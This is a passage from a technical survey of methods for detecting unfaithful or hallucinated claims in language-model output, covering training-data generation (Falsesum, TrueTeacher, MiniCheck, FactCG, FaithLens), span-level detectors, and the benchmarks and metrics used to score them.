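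The researchers added 100,000 of these examples to MNLI's 393,000 and trained RoBERTa on the mixture. Its average score on four benchmarks was 74.2%, compared with 69.0% when the added examples came from FactCC. Leaving out the intrinsic errors lowered the average by 5 points, and leaving out the extrinsic ones lowered it by 2. The extrinsic errors probably mattered less because the benchmarks consist mostly of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which contain few additions.

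Falsesum's sentences are also harder to classify without the source. A claim-only classifier scored 69% on them, compared with 82% on FactCC's. But in a manual check of 200 Falsesum sentences labelled unfaithful, 14% of the intrinsic ones and 19% of the extrinsic ones were faithful, sometimes because the model had filled in the missing phrase correctly.

### TrueTeacher: labelling real summaries

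In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used errors that summarisers made on their own instead of creating errors deliberately. They trained five T5 summarisers of different sizes on XSum and had them summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This gave about 1.4 million examples, a third of them unfaithful. The smallest summariser produced about 40% of the unfaithful ones, more than any other. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of its summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% for the largest summariser. Experts checked 100 examples and agreed with 89% of the labels.

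The detector was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters. When trained only on ANLI, an entailment dataset, it had an average AUC of 82.7% on the five summarisation datasets in *TRUE*. Adding the new data raised the average to 87.8%. FLAN-PaLM itself, which is about 50 times larger, scored 84.9%.

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers took 100,000 examples from each and added them to ANLI. All the added examples came from CNN and Daily Mail articles, so tests on XSum articles show how well the training transfers.

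| Added to ANLI | AUC, CNN/Daily Mail | AUC, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| FactCC | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| Falsesum | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9% | 86.0% |

Falsesum was as good as TrueTeacher on familiar articles, but on XSum it made the detector almost 10 points worse than adding no data. TrueTeacher was the only method that did not make the detector worse on XSum, though it had some advantage there because its summarisers had learned to write in XSum's style.

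Realistic text was only part of the reason for its success. Gekhman and colleagues also had FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's examples, which raised the average AUC from 80.8% to 85.3%. Real summaries with labels deliberately made as unreliable as Falsesum's gave 85.5%, and real summaries with good labels gave 86.4%. Correcting the labels helped about as much as replacing the artificial summaries.

### The gap since then

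Researchers still use artificial errors because natural ones are scarce. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a paper on Sinhala-to-English translation, calls the shortage of labelled natural errors a significant challenge. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to the errors models make on their own.

Other types of detector show the same gap. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Probes trained on hand-edited errors transferred poorly to natural ones. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro located errors in image captions with an F1 of 0.64 when the errors had been inserted, but only 0.10 when they were natural. The models ranked much the same on both kinds, so tests on artificial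 errors may still show which detector is better even when they greatly overstate how well detectors perform.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports more successful transfer. A detector trained on errors that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews found all 20 natural errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews. It also flagged 22.1% of the faithful reviews, which is about 250 false alarms, or 12 for every natural error, so a person would still have many flagged reviews to check.

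FactCC, DAE and Falsesum are now mainly of historical interest. Later detectors still train a fairly small model on automatically generated pairs of source and claim, as FactCC did, and use a large model to label them, as TrueTeacher did. Si and colleagues, for example, have a large reasoning model generate training examples with explanations, then filter out the poor ones.

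## Training a classifier on data written by language models

A classifier can often spot a swapped name or number by comparing the claim with a single sentence of the source. Many claims from current models are harder to check because they combine facts from several sentences, and only one of those facts may lack support. Developers now have large language models write examples of these harder claims, and they train a smaller model on the examples because it costs much less to run.

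### MiniCheck: leaving out one sentence

*MiniCheck* creates examples in two ways. One starts from a claim that a person wrote and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic claims.
2. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all these sentences. This document supports the claim.
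4. GPT-4 writes more documents, leaving out one of the sentences each time. It also checks that the other sentence in the pair and the rest of the claim do not imply the missing fact. If they don't, the new document no longer supports the claim.

For example, sentence A might be "Amara Osei and Paul Lindt set up the Leeds clinic." For Osei, GPT-4 might write "The Leeds clinic began as the Northgate Project" and "Amara Osei set up the Northgate Project." For Lindt, it might write "Everyone on the 2018 committee helped set up the Leeds clinic" and "Paul Lindt sat on the 2018 committee." Leaving out the second sentence about Osei gives the following labels.

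| Claim | Full document | Document without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Osei and Lindt set up the clinic | Supported | Unsupported |
| Osei set up the clinic | Supported | Unsupported |
| Lindt set up the clinic | Supported | Supported |

The same claim appears with both labels, so a classifier cannot learn to recognise errors from the claim alone, which it could do with FactCC's examples. The classifier also has to check every part of the claim, because the shorter document still supports the part about Lindt.

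The other method starts from a human-written document, which makes the text more realistic. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. Software then deletes the sentences of that third one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports each atomic claim in the summary. If the clinic text were one of these thirds and sentence A its summary, deleting "The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019" would leave a text that doesn't state what Osei and Lindt founded. GPT-4 also checks each summary against the other two thirds, which sometimes support it indirectly.

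The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from the entailment dataset ANLI, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. They trained Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on the mixture. The trained model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, close to GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking all the test examples with it cost $0.24, slightly more than with AlignScore, while GPT-4 cost over 400 times as much.

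The choice of data mattered more than the amount. The same Flan-T5 model scored only 61.4% when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples. AlignScore had already been trained on 4.7 million examples, and training it further on the 14,000 new ones raised its score from 70.4% to 72.7%.

### FactCG: chains of facts

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether MiniCheck's examples were as complex as real output. They used GPT-4o to turn each source into a graph, with entities as points and the relations between them as links. A claim's number of hops is the number of connected links needed to verify it. For example, "The clinic that Amara Osei founded treated 310 children last year" has two hops, one from Osei to the clinic and one from the clinic to the children.

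Of the claims MiniCheck's second method produced, 71% needed one hop and 6% needed three or more. In RAGTruth, a collection of responses by six language models, 16% to 25% of claims needed three or more hops, depending on the task. The count covers only supported claims, because an unsupported claim may have no matching path in the graph.

Lei and colleagues therefore used the graph to generate harder examples. A program picks a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions every entity in the chain. To create an unsupported example, GPT-4o removes one link from the document and leaves the claim unchanged. This method produced about 2,000 examples. Another 14,600 came from question-answering datasets whose questions require several facts, with each question and answer rewritten as a statement.

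The labels follow from how the examples are made, so GPT-4o never has to judge whether a document supports a claim. Lei and colleagues argue that this lets the classifier surpass the model that wrote its data. But the labels still depend on GPT-4o's editing. If it deletes a fact in one place but leaves a second mention, the claim is labeled unsupported even though the document still supports it.

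The best version of FactCG, a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% on LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, and a DeBERTa model trained on MiniCheck's data scored 74.1%. These figures depend on a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen using labelled validation examples that many users won't have.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether detectors combine evidence from multiple sentences. They used WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims with their cited sources. They took supported claims that needed at least two source sentences and deleted one of those sentences. A detector should accept the claim before the deletion and reject it afterwards. Of the claims each detector accepted at first, AlignScore rejected only 18% after the deletion, and the DeBERTa versions of MiniCheck and FactCG rejected 38% and 45%. A RoBERTa version of FactCG did best, at 54%.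 MiniCheck's low score is surprising because its training examples were made by leaving out needed sentences in the same way. The detectors apparently accept many claims because the source is about the right subject and supports part of the claim.

### ClearCheck: learning from written reasoning

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in a later MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. It did well on most datasets, but its macro-F1 was only 59.3 on CoverBench, which includes tables and structured data, and 74.9 on HoVer, where a claim may draw on four Wikipedia articles. OpenAI's o1, given nine worked examples in its prompt, scored 75.1 and 85.3 on the same two datasets.

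Their own detector, ClearCheck, is trained on claims that link several documents. A language model extracts a fact from one Wikipedia article, such as "Computers can execute programs." It then writes a question about that fact ("What is a computer program?") and answers it from another article. Repeating this gives a list of linked facts, which the model combines into a claim. Removing some of the articles or changing a detail makes the claim unsupported.

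ClearCheck also learns from reasoning. For each example, Llama 3.1 405B wrote both a direct verdict and a step-by-step argument ending in a verdict. Seo and colleagues trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce both, minimising the average of the two losses:

loss = ½ × [−log P(verdict) − log P(reasoning, verdict)]

where both probabilities are conditional on the document and the claim. The training set combined 57,000 ANLI examples with 25,000 of the new ones. Adding the new examples raised macro-F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench and from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer.

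Users can ask ClearCheck for its reasoning and verdict or for the verdict alone. Its overall macro-F1 was 83.8 either way. A version trained only on direct verdicts scored 80.9, so the reasoning seems to have helped during training, even though ClearCheck did not need to write it out afterwards. The practical benefit of showing the reasoning is that users can check it for mistakes.

### FaithLens: filtering a teacher's explanations

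FaithLens, which Si and colleagues introduced in December 2025, combines most of these ideas. It is also based on Llama 3.1 8B and writes its reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then a verdict.

It uses the same 52,268 training examples as FactCG. Si and colleagues set aside the 16,714 multi-hop examples for reinforcement learning and used the other 35,554, from ANLI and MiniCheck, for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples had labels but no explanations, so a larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each one. Three filters then removed about two thirds of these examples.

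| Filter | Rule for keeping an example | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The teacher's verdict matches the existing label | 14,258 | 21,296 |
| Explanation | The explanation makes the untrained Llama model more confident in the correct label | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| Diversity | The example helps with at least half of a varied set of test cases | 5,004 | 11,929 |

The label filter removed 40% of the examples. This doesn't mean the teacher was wrong 40% of the time, because some labels were assigned automatically and the ANLI examples were chosen for their difficulty. The filter discards an example whether the teacher or the label is wrong, so it probably removes many hard cases along with the mislabelled ones.

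The explanation filter measures confidence by perplexity. For a label of n tokens, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token))

For a label of one token, perplexity is 1/P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the label. If the explanation raises the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.8, perplexity falls from 2 to 1.25 and the example stays. The model's input includes the teacher's reasoning both with and without the explanation, so the explanation has to help beyond what the reasoning already provides.

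For the diversity filter, Si and colleagues grouped the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each. They kept a candidate if placing it in the prompt as a demonstration lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least five of the ten central examples. This filter is meant to prevent the first two from leaving mostly easy examples of a few types.

Fine-tuning trains the Llama model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and explanation along with the correct verdict. The whole process uses 28,643 examples, including the unfiltered ones for reinforcement learning.

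### Rewarding verdicts and explanations

Fine-tuning only teaches the model to imitate. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes seven responses to each example, and software scores each response:

R = R_verdict + R_explanation + R_format

Each part of the reward is 0 or 1. R_verdict is 1 if the verdict is correct, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout. An untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B receives the document, the claim and the explanation, then outputs its own verdict. R_explanation is 1 if that verdict is correct.

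For sentence B, "The Leeds clinic treated 310 patients last year", three responses might score as follows:

| Verdict | Explanation | Untrained model's verdict | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | "310 is the number of children. The total was 4,200." | Unfaithful | 3 |
| Unfaithful | "The claim concerns last year's patients." | Faithful | 2 |
| Faithful | "The document contains the figure 310." | Faithful | 1 |

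Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Here the average is 2, so the first response would become more likely relative to the third.

The weaker model is useful because it depends on the explanation. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think instead, GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations' quality fell from 90.4 to 86.5 out of 100. A strong model can probably reach the right verdict even when the explanation is bad, so bad explanations are still rewarded.

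However, this reward favours explanations that convey the correct verdict, even if they do not give good reasons for it. For example, "The document does not support this claim" might lead the untrained model to the right verdict, but the user would learn nothing about the error from it.

### Scores and costs

Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, using versions that Seo and colleagues had cleaned of doubtful labels. Si and colleagues reported the cost of checking about 1,200 claims only for FaithLens and the general language models.

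| Detector | Average macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think (the teacher) | 84.4 | $1.2 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | |
| FactCG | 78.2 | |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | |

FaithLens outscored its teacher. That is possible because the labels did not come from the teacher. Fine-tuning kept only the cases where the teacher's answer matched the label, and reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that matched the label.

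GPT-5.2 costs about 150 times as much as FaithLens, but its figure is the price of using the API, while FaithLens's covers only computing time at $0.80 per GPU-hour. A company that rents a GPU and checks only a few claims an hour would mostly pay for idle time. FaithLens is also slower than a detector of the same size that outputs only a label, because it writes out its reasoning and explanation first.

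To see which steps mattered, Si and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full FaithLens | 86.4 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 |
| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 |
| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 |
| Without fine-tuning (reinforcement learning only) | 83.4 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 |
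| Without any filter | 81.2 |
| Fine-tuned on all 52,000 labels, with no explanations | 79.1 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from fine-tuning on the labels, which adds almost 23 points even without explanations or filters. The rest of the method adds another seven. Of these other parts, filtering has the largest effect, so the nearly 24,000 examples it removes appear to have done more harm than good. Removing the explanation filter or the explanation reward barely changes the verdicts, but it lowers the explanations' ratings from 90.4 to 83.4 and 84.7, respectively.

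The method also works on other models. It raised the average of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 73.3 to 83.4, and that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 73.9 to 84.9.

### What a 0.3-point lead establishes

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to show that it is the better detector. Eleven of the 12 test sets contain only 83 to 93 claims each, and HoVer contains 281. In a set of 90, one changed verdict moves accuracy by about 1.1 points and the average over all 12 sets by about 0.09, so three or four changed verdicts could erase the lead. If macro-F1 is treated as plain accuracy, each average has a standard error of roughly one point.

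GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 datasets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on HoVer. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because it beat GPT-5.2 by 6.3 points on XSum summaries and by 7.4 on summaries of council meetings.

Changing the prompt can shift a model's score by more than the gap between the two models. When Si and colleagues asked the general models to explain their answers before giving a verdict, GPT-4.1's average rose from 83.0 to 84.0, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think's fell from 84.4 to 82.2, and GPT-5.2's hardly changed. Adding worked examples to the prompt had a much larger effect, raising o1 from 76.8 to 85.1 and GPT-4o from 76.1 to 82.5. Si and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 with examples, but a gain of 0.4 points would put it ahead. Such a gain is likely but not certain, since Seo and colleagues found that examples helped all but one of the 12 language models they tested.

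FaithLens's lead of almost six points over the other specialised detectors looks much safer, but the comparison gives some models lower scores than an earlier paper did. Si and colleagues write that they copied results from Seo and colleagues where available. However, Seo and colleagues' results for the same 12 cleaned datasets average 85.1 for MiniCheck, 86.3 for ClearCheck and 90.3 for o1 with worked examples, compared with 80.7, 80.1 and 85.1 in the FaithLens comparison.

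The lower figures are close to what Seo and colleagues got before cleaning the data, so the two papers may have used different versions of the test sets. FaithLens's lead over ClearCheck would almost disappear if FaithLens was scored on the cleaned version and ClearCheck on the original, but it would stand if both were scored on the original. The comparisons between versions of FaithLens are more reliable, as is the comparison with GPT-5.2, because Si and colleagues ran both of those models themselves.

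The results suggest that a model with 8 billion parameters can roughly match GPT-5.2 on short checks of this kind, at a small fraction of the price. They do not show how FaithLens compares with the general models released since December 2025.

### A 2026 comparison

In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) compared a small trained model with a more recent general one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) on RAGTruth responses that experts had labelled, and gave GPT-5.4-mini the same task without examples. The table shows the AUC for each of RAGTruth's three tasks.

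| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 76.1% | 64.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.8% | 82.0% | 86.8% |

The fine-tuned model had a considerable advantage because its training and test examples came from the same collection. GPT-5.4-mini is also the small version of its model, so the result does not show that Qwen3-4B would beat the strongest general models. The gap was narrower, 87.0% against 84.6%, on answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset.

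Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not work well for every model. Parchiev and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTa, the type of model FactCG is based on, and it scored only 63.0% on summaries and 49.0% on descriptions of data, which is no better than guessing. A developer who can collect expert labels for an application may benefit from fine-tuning a small language model on them, but should test more than one base model.

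### Do the explanations show how the verdict was reached?

Si and colleagues measured only how useful the explanations were to readers, not whether they described how the detector reached its verdict. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. FaithLens averaged 90.4 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2 and 84.1 for GPT-4o. Three students also compared explanations by FaithLens and GPT-4o for 120 claims. They preferred FaithLens's for informativeness in 47% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12%, but GPT-4o had a slight advantage in readability.

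GPT-4.1 rated FaithLens's explanations only where the verdict was correct, so the ratings do not cover explanations of wrong verdicts. A fluent explanation could do the most harm in those cases, by persuading the user to accept the mistake.

The explanation may play only a limited part in FaithLens's verdict. FaithLens writes it after the reasoning, and the reward depends on whether the explanation helps another model, not on whether it matches the reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained on both reasoning and explanations scored 82.6, compared with 81.2 for reasoning alone and 75.8 for explanations alone. The reasoning therefore seems to contribute more to accuracy, although it may not fully reflect the model's internal process either. A more direct test would be to replace the explanation with one that argues for the opposite verdict and see whether FaithLens changes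 its answer.

Users can still check an explanation against the source. In one of Si and colleagues' examples, the claim is that two American laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, both prohibit deceptive advertising. According to FaithLens's explanation, the source, which is about 3,500 words long, discusses the FTC Act and names several other laws but never mentions the Lanham Act. A reader can confirm this with a text search, regardless of how FaithLens reached its verdict.

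## Marking the unsupported words

A detector that judges only whole sentences leaves the reader to find the error. In sentence C, "The clinic, which is free of charge, opened in 2019", a more precise detector would mark only "which is free of charge". Researchers call a marked stretch of words a span. A reader can check the marked words first, and an editing system can delete or rewrite them without changing the rest.

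People can disagree about which words to mark. In sentence B, "The Leeds clinic treated 310 patients last year", one person might mark "310", which should be 4,200. Another might mark "310 patients", since "310 children" would also be correct. Both have found the same error, but their different spans complicate training and testing.

### RAGTruth

Several span detectors were trained on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 17,790 responses from six language models. The models answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and reviews. Two annotators marked the errors in each response, and a third review settled considerable differences. They marked 14,289 spans in total. About 43% of all responses contained at least one marked span, as did 69% of the venue descriptions.

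Each span is labeled as an evident conflict with the source, a subtle conflict, an evident baseless addition, or a subtle baseless addition. In one evident conflict, the source gives weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the response gives weeks 20 to 32. Baseless additions were much more common than conflicts.

The annotators marked details that were missing from the source even if they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. These spans have an extra label, so users who define errors more leniently can leave them out. Another label covers cases where a model read an empty data field as "no". The two annotators agreed on whether there was an error in 91.8% of responses, but their agreement on spans was only 78.8%.

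Niu and colleagues scored detectors by the characters they marked. If a detector marks *m* characters, the annotators marked *n*, and *k* characters are in both sets, then

character F1 = 2k / (m + n)

When prompted to list the errors, GPT-4-turbo found 61% of the wrong characters, but only 18% of the characters it marked were wrong, giving an F1 of 28.3%. Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth, reached an F1 of 52.7% and found evident errors more often than subtle ones.

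### One label per token

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, treat the task as labelling each token, a word or part of a word. Their detector is based on ModernBERT, a successor to BERT that can read 8,192 tokens instead of 512. The extra length matters because RAGTruth examples average about 800 tokens. The detector works in four steps:

1. Software joins the source, the question and the answer into one sequence, with markers between them.
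2. ModernBERT turns every token into a vector, as BERT did with the opening marker in FactCC.
3. An added layer gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. In training, the correct label is 1 for tokens inside a marked span and 0 for other answer tokens. The source and question tokens have no labels.
4. Software merges neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans.

For sentence C, the probabilities might be 0.30 for "which", 0.42 for "is", 0.94 for "free", 0.88 for "of" and 0.96 for "charge", with all other words below 0.1. The detector would output the span "free of charge". If "of" had scored 0.45, the detector would output two spans, "free" and "charge", because the last step doesn't require a span to be a complete phrase.

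The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters and reached a character F1 of 58.9% on RAGTruth, higher than a fine-tuned Llama more than 30 times its size. The exact size of the lead is uncertain because Niu and colleagues had not published their scoring code, so Kovács and Recski had to write their own. LettuceDetect and Llama were almost equal at judging whole responses (79.2% and 78.7%). LettuceDetect was weakest on summaries, where it found only 35% of the wrong characters.

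Human annotation on this scale is expensive. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built the PsiloQA dataset without it. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passages, which made errors likely. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and marked the errors. This produced 63,792 training examples in 14 languages. The labelling cost $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which is less than a tenth of the size, cost roughly $3,000.

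To check GPT-4o's labels, three people marked 100 of the English answers. Agreement was measured by intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters both sides marked divided by the number at least one side marked. GPT-4o's IoU with the people's combined marks was 71.0%, not far below the 76.8% that the people averaged with one another.

A ModernBERT model trained on PsiloQA had an IoU of 68.2% on its English test set, compared with 43.3% for LettuceDetect. The PsiloQA model had an advantage because GPT-4o had labelled both its training data and the test data. A fairer test used Mu-SHROOM, a set of answers labelled by people. On that test, a multilingual relative of ModernBERT reached 58.5% after training on the English part of PsiloQA and 40.3% after training on RAGTruth's questions. But PsiloQA's answers came from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, so this isn't strong evidence of general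 ability. On a third benchmark, both versions scored about 14%.

PsiloQA's errors also come mostly from faulty recall, because the answering models never saw the source. A model that misreads a passage in its prompt may make different mistakes. Still, the method is easy to transfer to new languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used LettuceDetect's software to generate training data for Icelandic and Danish detectors.

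### Writing out the errors

A generative model can quote the unsupported phrases instead of labelling tokens. The Llama model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned does this, and software then has to find each phrase in the response. The search is ambiguous if a phrase occurs twice and fails if the model misquotes it.

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) presents FAVA, which rewrites the whole text with tags that mark deletions, replacements and types of error. In sentence B, it might mark "310" as a wrong entity and insert "4,200". In sentence C, it might mark "which is free of charge" for deletion as unverifiable. The other error types are wrong relations, contradictory sentences, invented things and subjective statements.

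FAVA is a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 35,000 examples. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made most of the examples by rewriting Wikipedia passages in various styles and inserting errors one type at a time. FAVA learned to restore the correct text and mark each change.

FAVA was designed to check facts against documents retrieved from Wikipedia, but it can also check them against the source in a prompt. Its edits raised the FActScore, the share of supported claims, of Alpaca-13B's biographies from 42.5% to 51.8%. FAVA's edits also raised the score of ChatGPT's biographies from 66.7% to 70.0%, while ChatGPT's own edits, made with retrieved documents, lowered it to 62.7%. FAVA was weaker on invented and unverifiable claims, which often require searching more than the five documents it receives. In *FRED* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a newer small model, detected errors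 in FAVA's data better than OpenAI's o3 did.

### Using a model's activations

Probes, the small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, can also mark unsupported spans. The language model processes the source, question and answer once, with its parameters unchanged. The probe then uses the activations at each part of the answer to estimate the probability of an error there.

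Parchiev and colleagues compared probes on Qwen3-4B's activations with trained judges, which work from the text. On whole RAGTruth responses, the best probes had an AUC of 83% to 88%, depending on the task, 5.5 to 9 points below the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge. On the English part of PsiloQA, the gap was smaller for character F1, with 74.8% for the best judge and 73.2% for the best probe, but the judge was clearly better on IoU (69.3% against 61.2%).

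Those F1 scores are less impressive than they look because about half the characters in this test appear to be inside marked spans, so flagging every character would already give an F1 of about 68%. Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when labelled spans are scarce and trained judges when they are plentiful.

The start of an unsupported span is particularly hard to find. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to label each token as the start of an error, its continuation, or neither. In their RAGTruth test data, only 57 of 11,914 tokens started an error, and the best F1 for finding them was 0.28. They also found that a second model's activations, recorded as it read the text, could work as well as or better than those of the model that wrote it, even when the second model was smaller. Users of closed models may therefore still be able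 to use probes.

### SHAM-Bench

Most of these detectors did best on data like their own training data. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared them on 6,461 examples from six human-labelled datasets. The examples cover questions with and without a source, descriptions of data, biographies, summaries and translations. Where a dataset had no source, GPT-5 retrieved one.

The overall score is the plain average of the six task scores. RAGTruth supplies 41% of the examples, including all the data for two tasks and part of the summaries. The last column below therefore averages only the three tasks with no RAGTruth data: questions without a source, biographies and translations.

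| Detector | Span F1, six tasks | Span F1, three tasks without RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.373 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.454 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.301 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.325 |
| ModernBERT trained on PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.306 |

GPT-5-mini led clearly on the three tasks without RAGTruth, although it is the small version of its model and had no special training for the task. It also had the best overall score when detectors only had to identify the faulty sentence (0.691, versus 0.638 for the next best). Reasoning before answering helped, since its span F1 was 0.425 without it.

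The next table shows how much the results depend on the dataset. The "flag everything" column gives the highest score a detector could get by marking every word. If a share *p* of the words is wrong, this detector's precision is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Dataset | Words marked wrong | Flag everything | PsiloQA | RAGTruth-trained | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
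| Summaries by older models | 47% | 0.64 | 0.547 | 0.357 | 0.514 |
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 33% | 0.49 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.642 |
| FaithBench summaries | 15% | 0.27 | 0.225 | 0.323 | 0.387 |
| RAGTruth answers | 4% | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 3% | 0.06 | 0.053 | 0.835 | 0.541 |

The PsiloQA detector flags too many words throughout. This does little harm on the first two datasets, where a third or half of the words are wrong, so the detector seems good there and useless on the last two. Huang and Lane trace the over-flagging to its training data, because 96% of the examples contained an error. The RAGTruth-trained model flags too few words where errors are common, because most of its training summaries had few errors or none.

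The scoring rewards that caution. SHAM-Bench appears to average the F1 scores of individual responses, giving a score of 1 when a detector marks nothing in a faithful response. About 70% of the summaries in RAGTruth as a whole are faithful. If the test set is similar, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.70 on RAGTruth summaries, more than GPT-5-mini. This scoring method probably explains why Niu and colleagues reported an F1 of only 0.388 for their model on such summaries, compared with 0.835 here. High scores therefore need to be compared with the score for flagging nothing when most of the text is faithful, and with the score for flagging everything when most of it is wrong.

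Errors in the human labels also affect the results. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 75% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. When GPT-5.4 examined the other 2,524, it classed 64% as labelling errors, such as spans that the source supported. No person verified these classifications, so the 64% is a rough estimate. Most of the remaining misses were subtle, such as a general rule drawn from a single example.

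### How the boundaries change the score

Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether it is compared with annotations of characters, words, entities or sentences, using the usual metric for each. In sentence C, for example, a detector that marks only "free of charge" gets full credit if annotators mark whole sentences, because it has identified the faulty sentence, but it may get none if they mark exact spans.

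Suppose that an annotator marked "which is free of charge", which has 23 characters including spaces. Under exact match, a prediction counts only if it has the same start and end. Character F1 gives partial credit for overlap. Belikova and Rykov propose a third metric, Span Coverage F1, which is the harmonic mean of two shares:

- precision = predicted spans that lie entirely inside a marked span / all predicted spans
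- recall = marked spans that contain a predicted span / all marked spans

| Predicted span | Exact match | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "which is free of charge" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "free of charge" | 0 | 0.76 | 1 |
| "f" | 0 | 0.08 | 1 |
| ", which is free of charge," | 0 | 0.94 | 0 |

The second prediction has 14 characters, all of them correct, so its character F1 is 2 × 14 / (14 + 23), or 0.76. Exact match gives it no credit, although most readers would consider it right. Span Coverage F1 gives it full credit, but also gives full credit to the single letter "f" and none to the last prediction, which extends past the marked span by only two commas and a space.

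Annotators often mark a longer or shorter version of the same span, and Span Coverage F1 addresses this problem. In Mu-SHROOM, several annotators marked each answer, and 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed did so in this way. When Belikova and Rykov scored one annotator's marks against everything the others had marked, exact match averaged 0.07, character F1 0.57 and Span Coverage F1 0.75. But marking one character inside each span earned a perfect Span Coverage F1 while covering only 3.1% of the marked text. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with a measure of overlap, such as character F1.

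Which metric matters more depends on the use. A reader who sees "free of charge" highlighted will find the error, so a shorter span does little harm. But an editing system that deletes only those words would leave the ungrammatical sentence "The clinic, which is, opened in 2019."

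## Testing a detector against human judgements

A detector's accuracy is its agreement with people who have read the same outputs and labelled them faithful or unfaithful. Researchers who build a test set from such labels choose which outputs to include, how to instruct the annotators, how to combine their votes and how to measure agreement. Each choice can change which detector scores best.

### Building a test set

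FRANK, the test set that Pagnoni and colleagues built in 2021, is an example of careful design. They collected summaries from five models for 250 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from four models for 250 XSum articles. Including several models matters because their error rates differ widely. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 74% of the summaries by a simple early model contained an error, compared with 27% of BART's.

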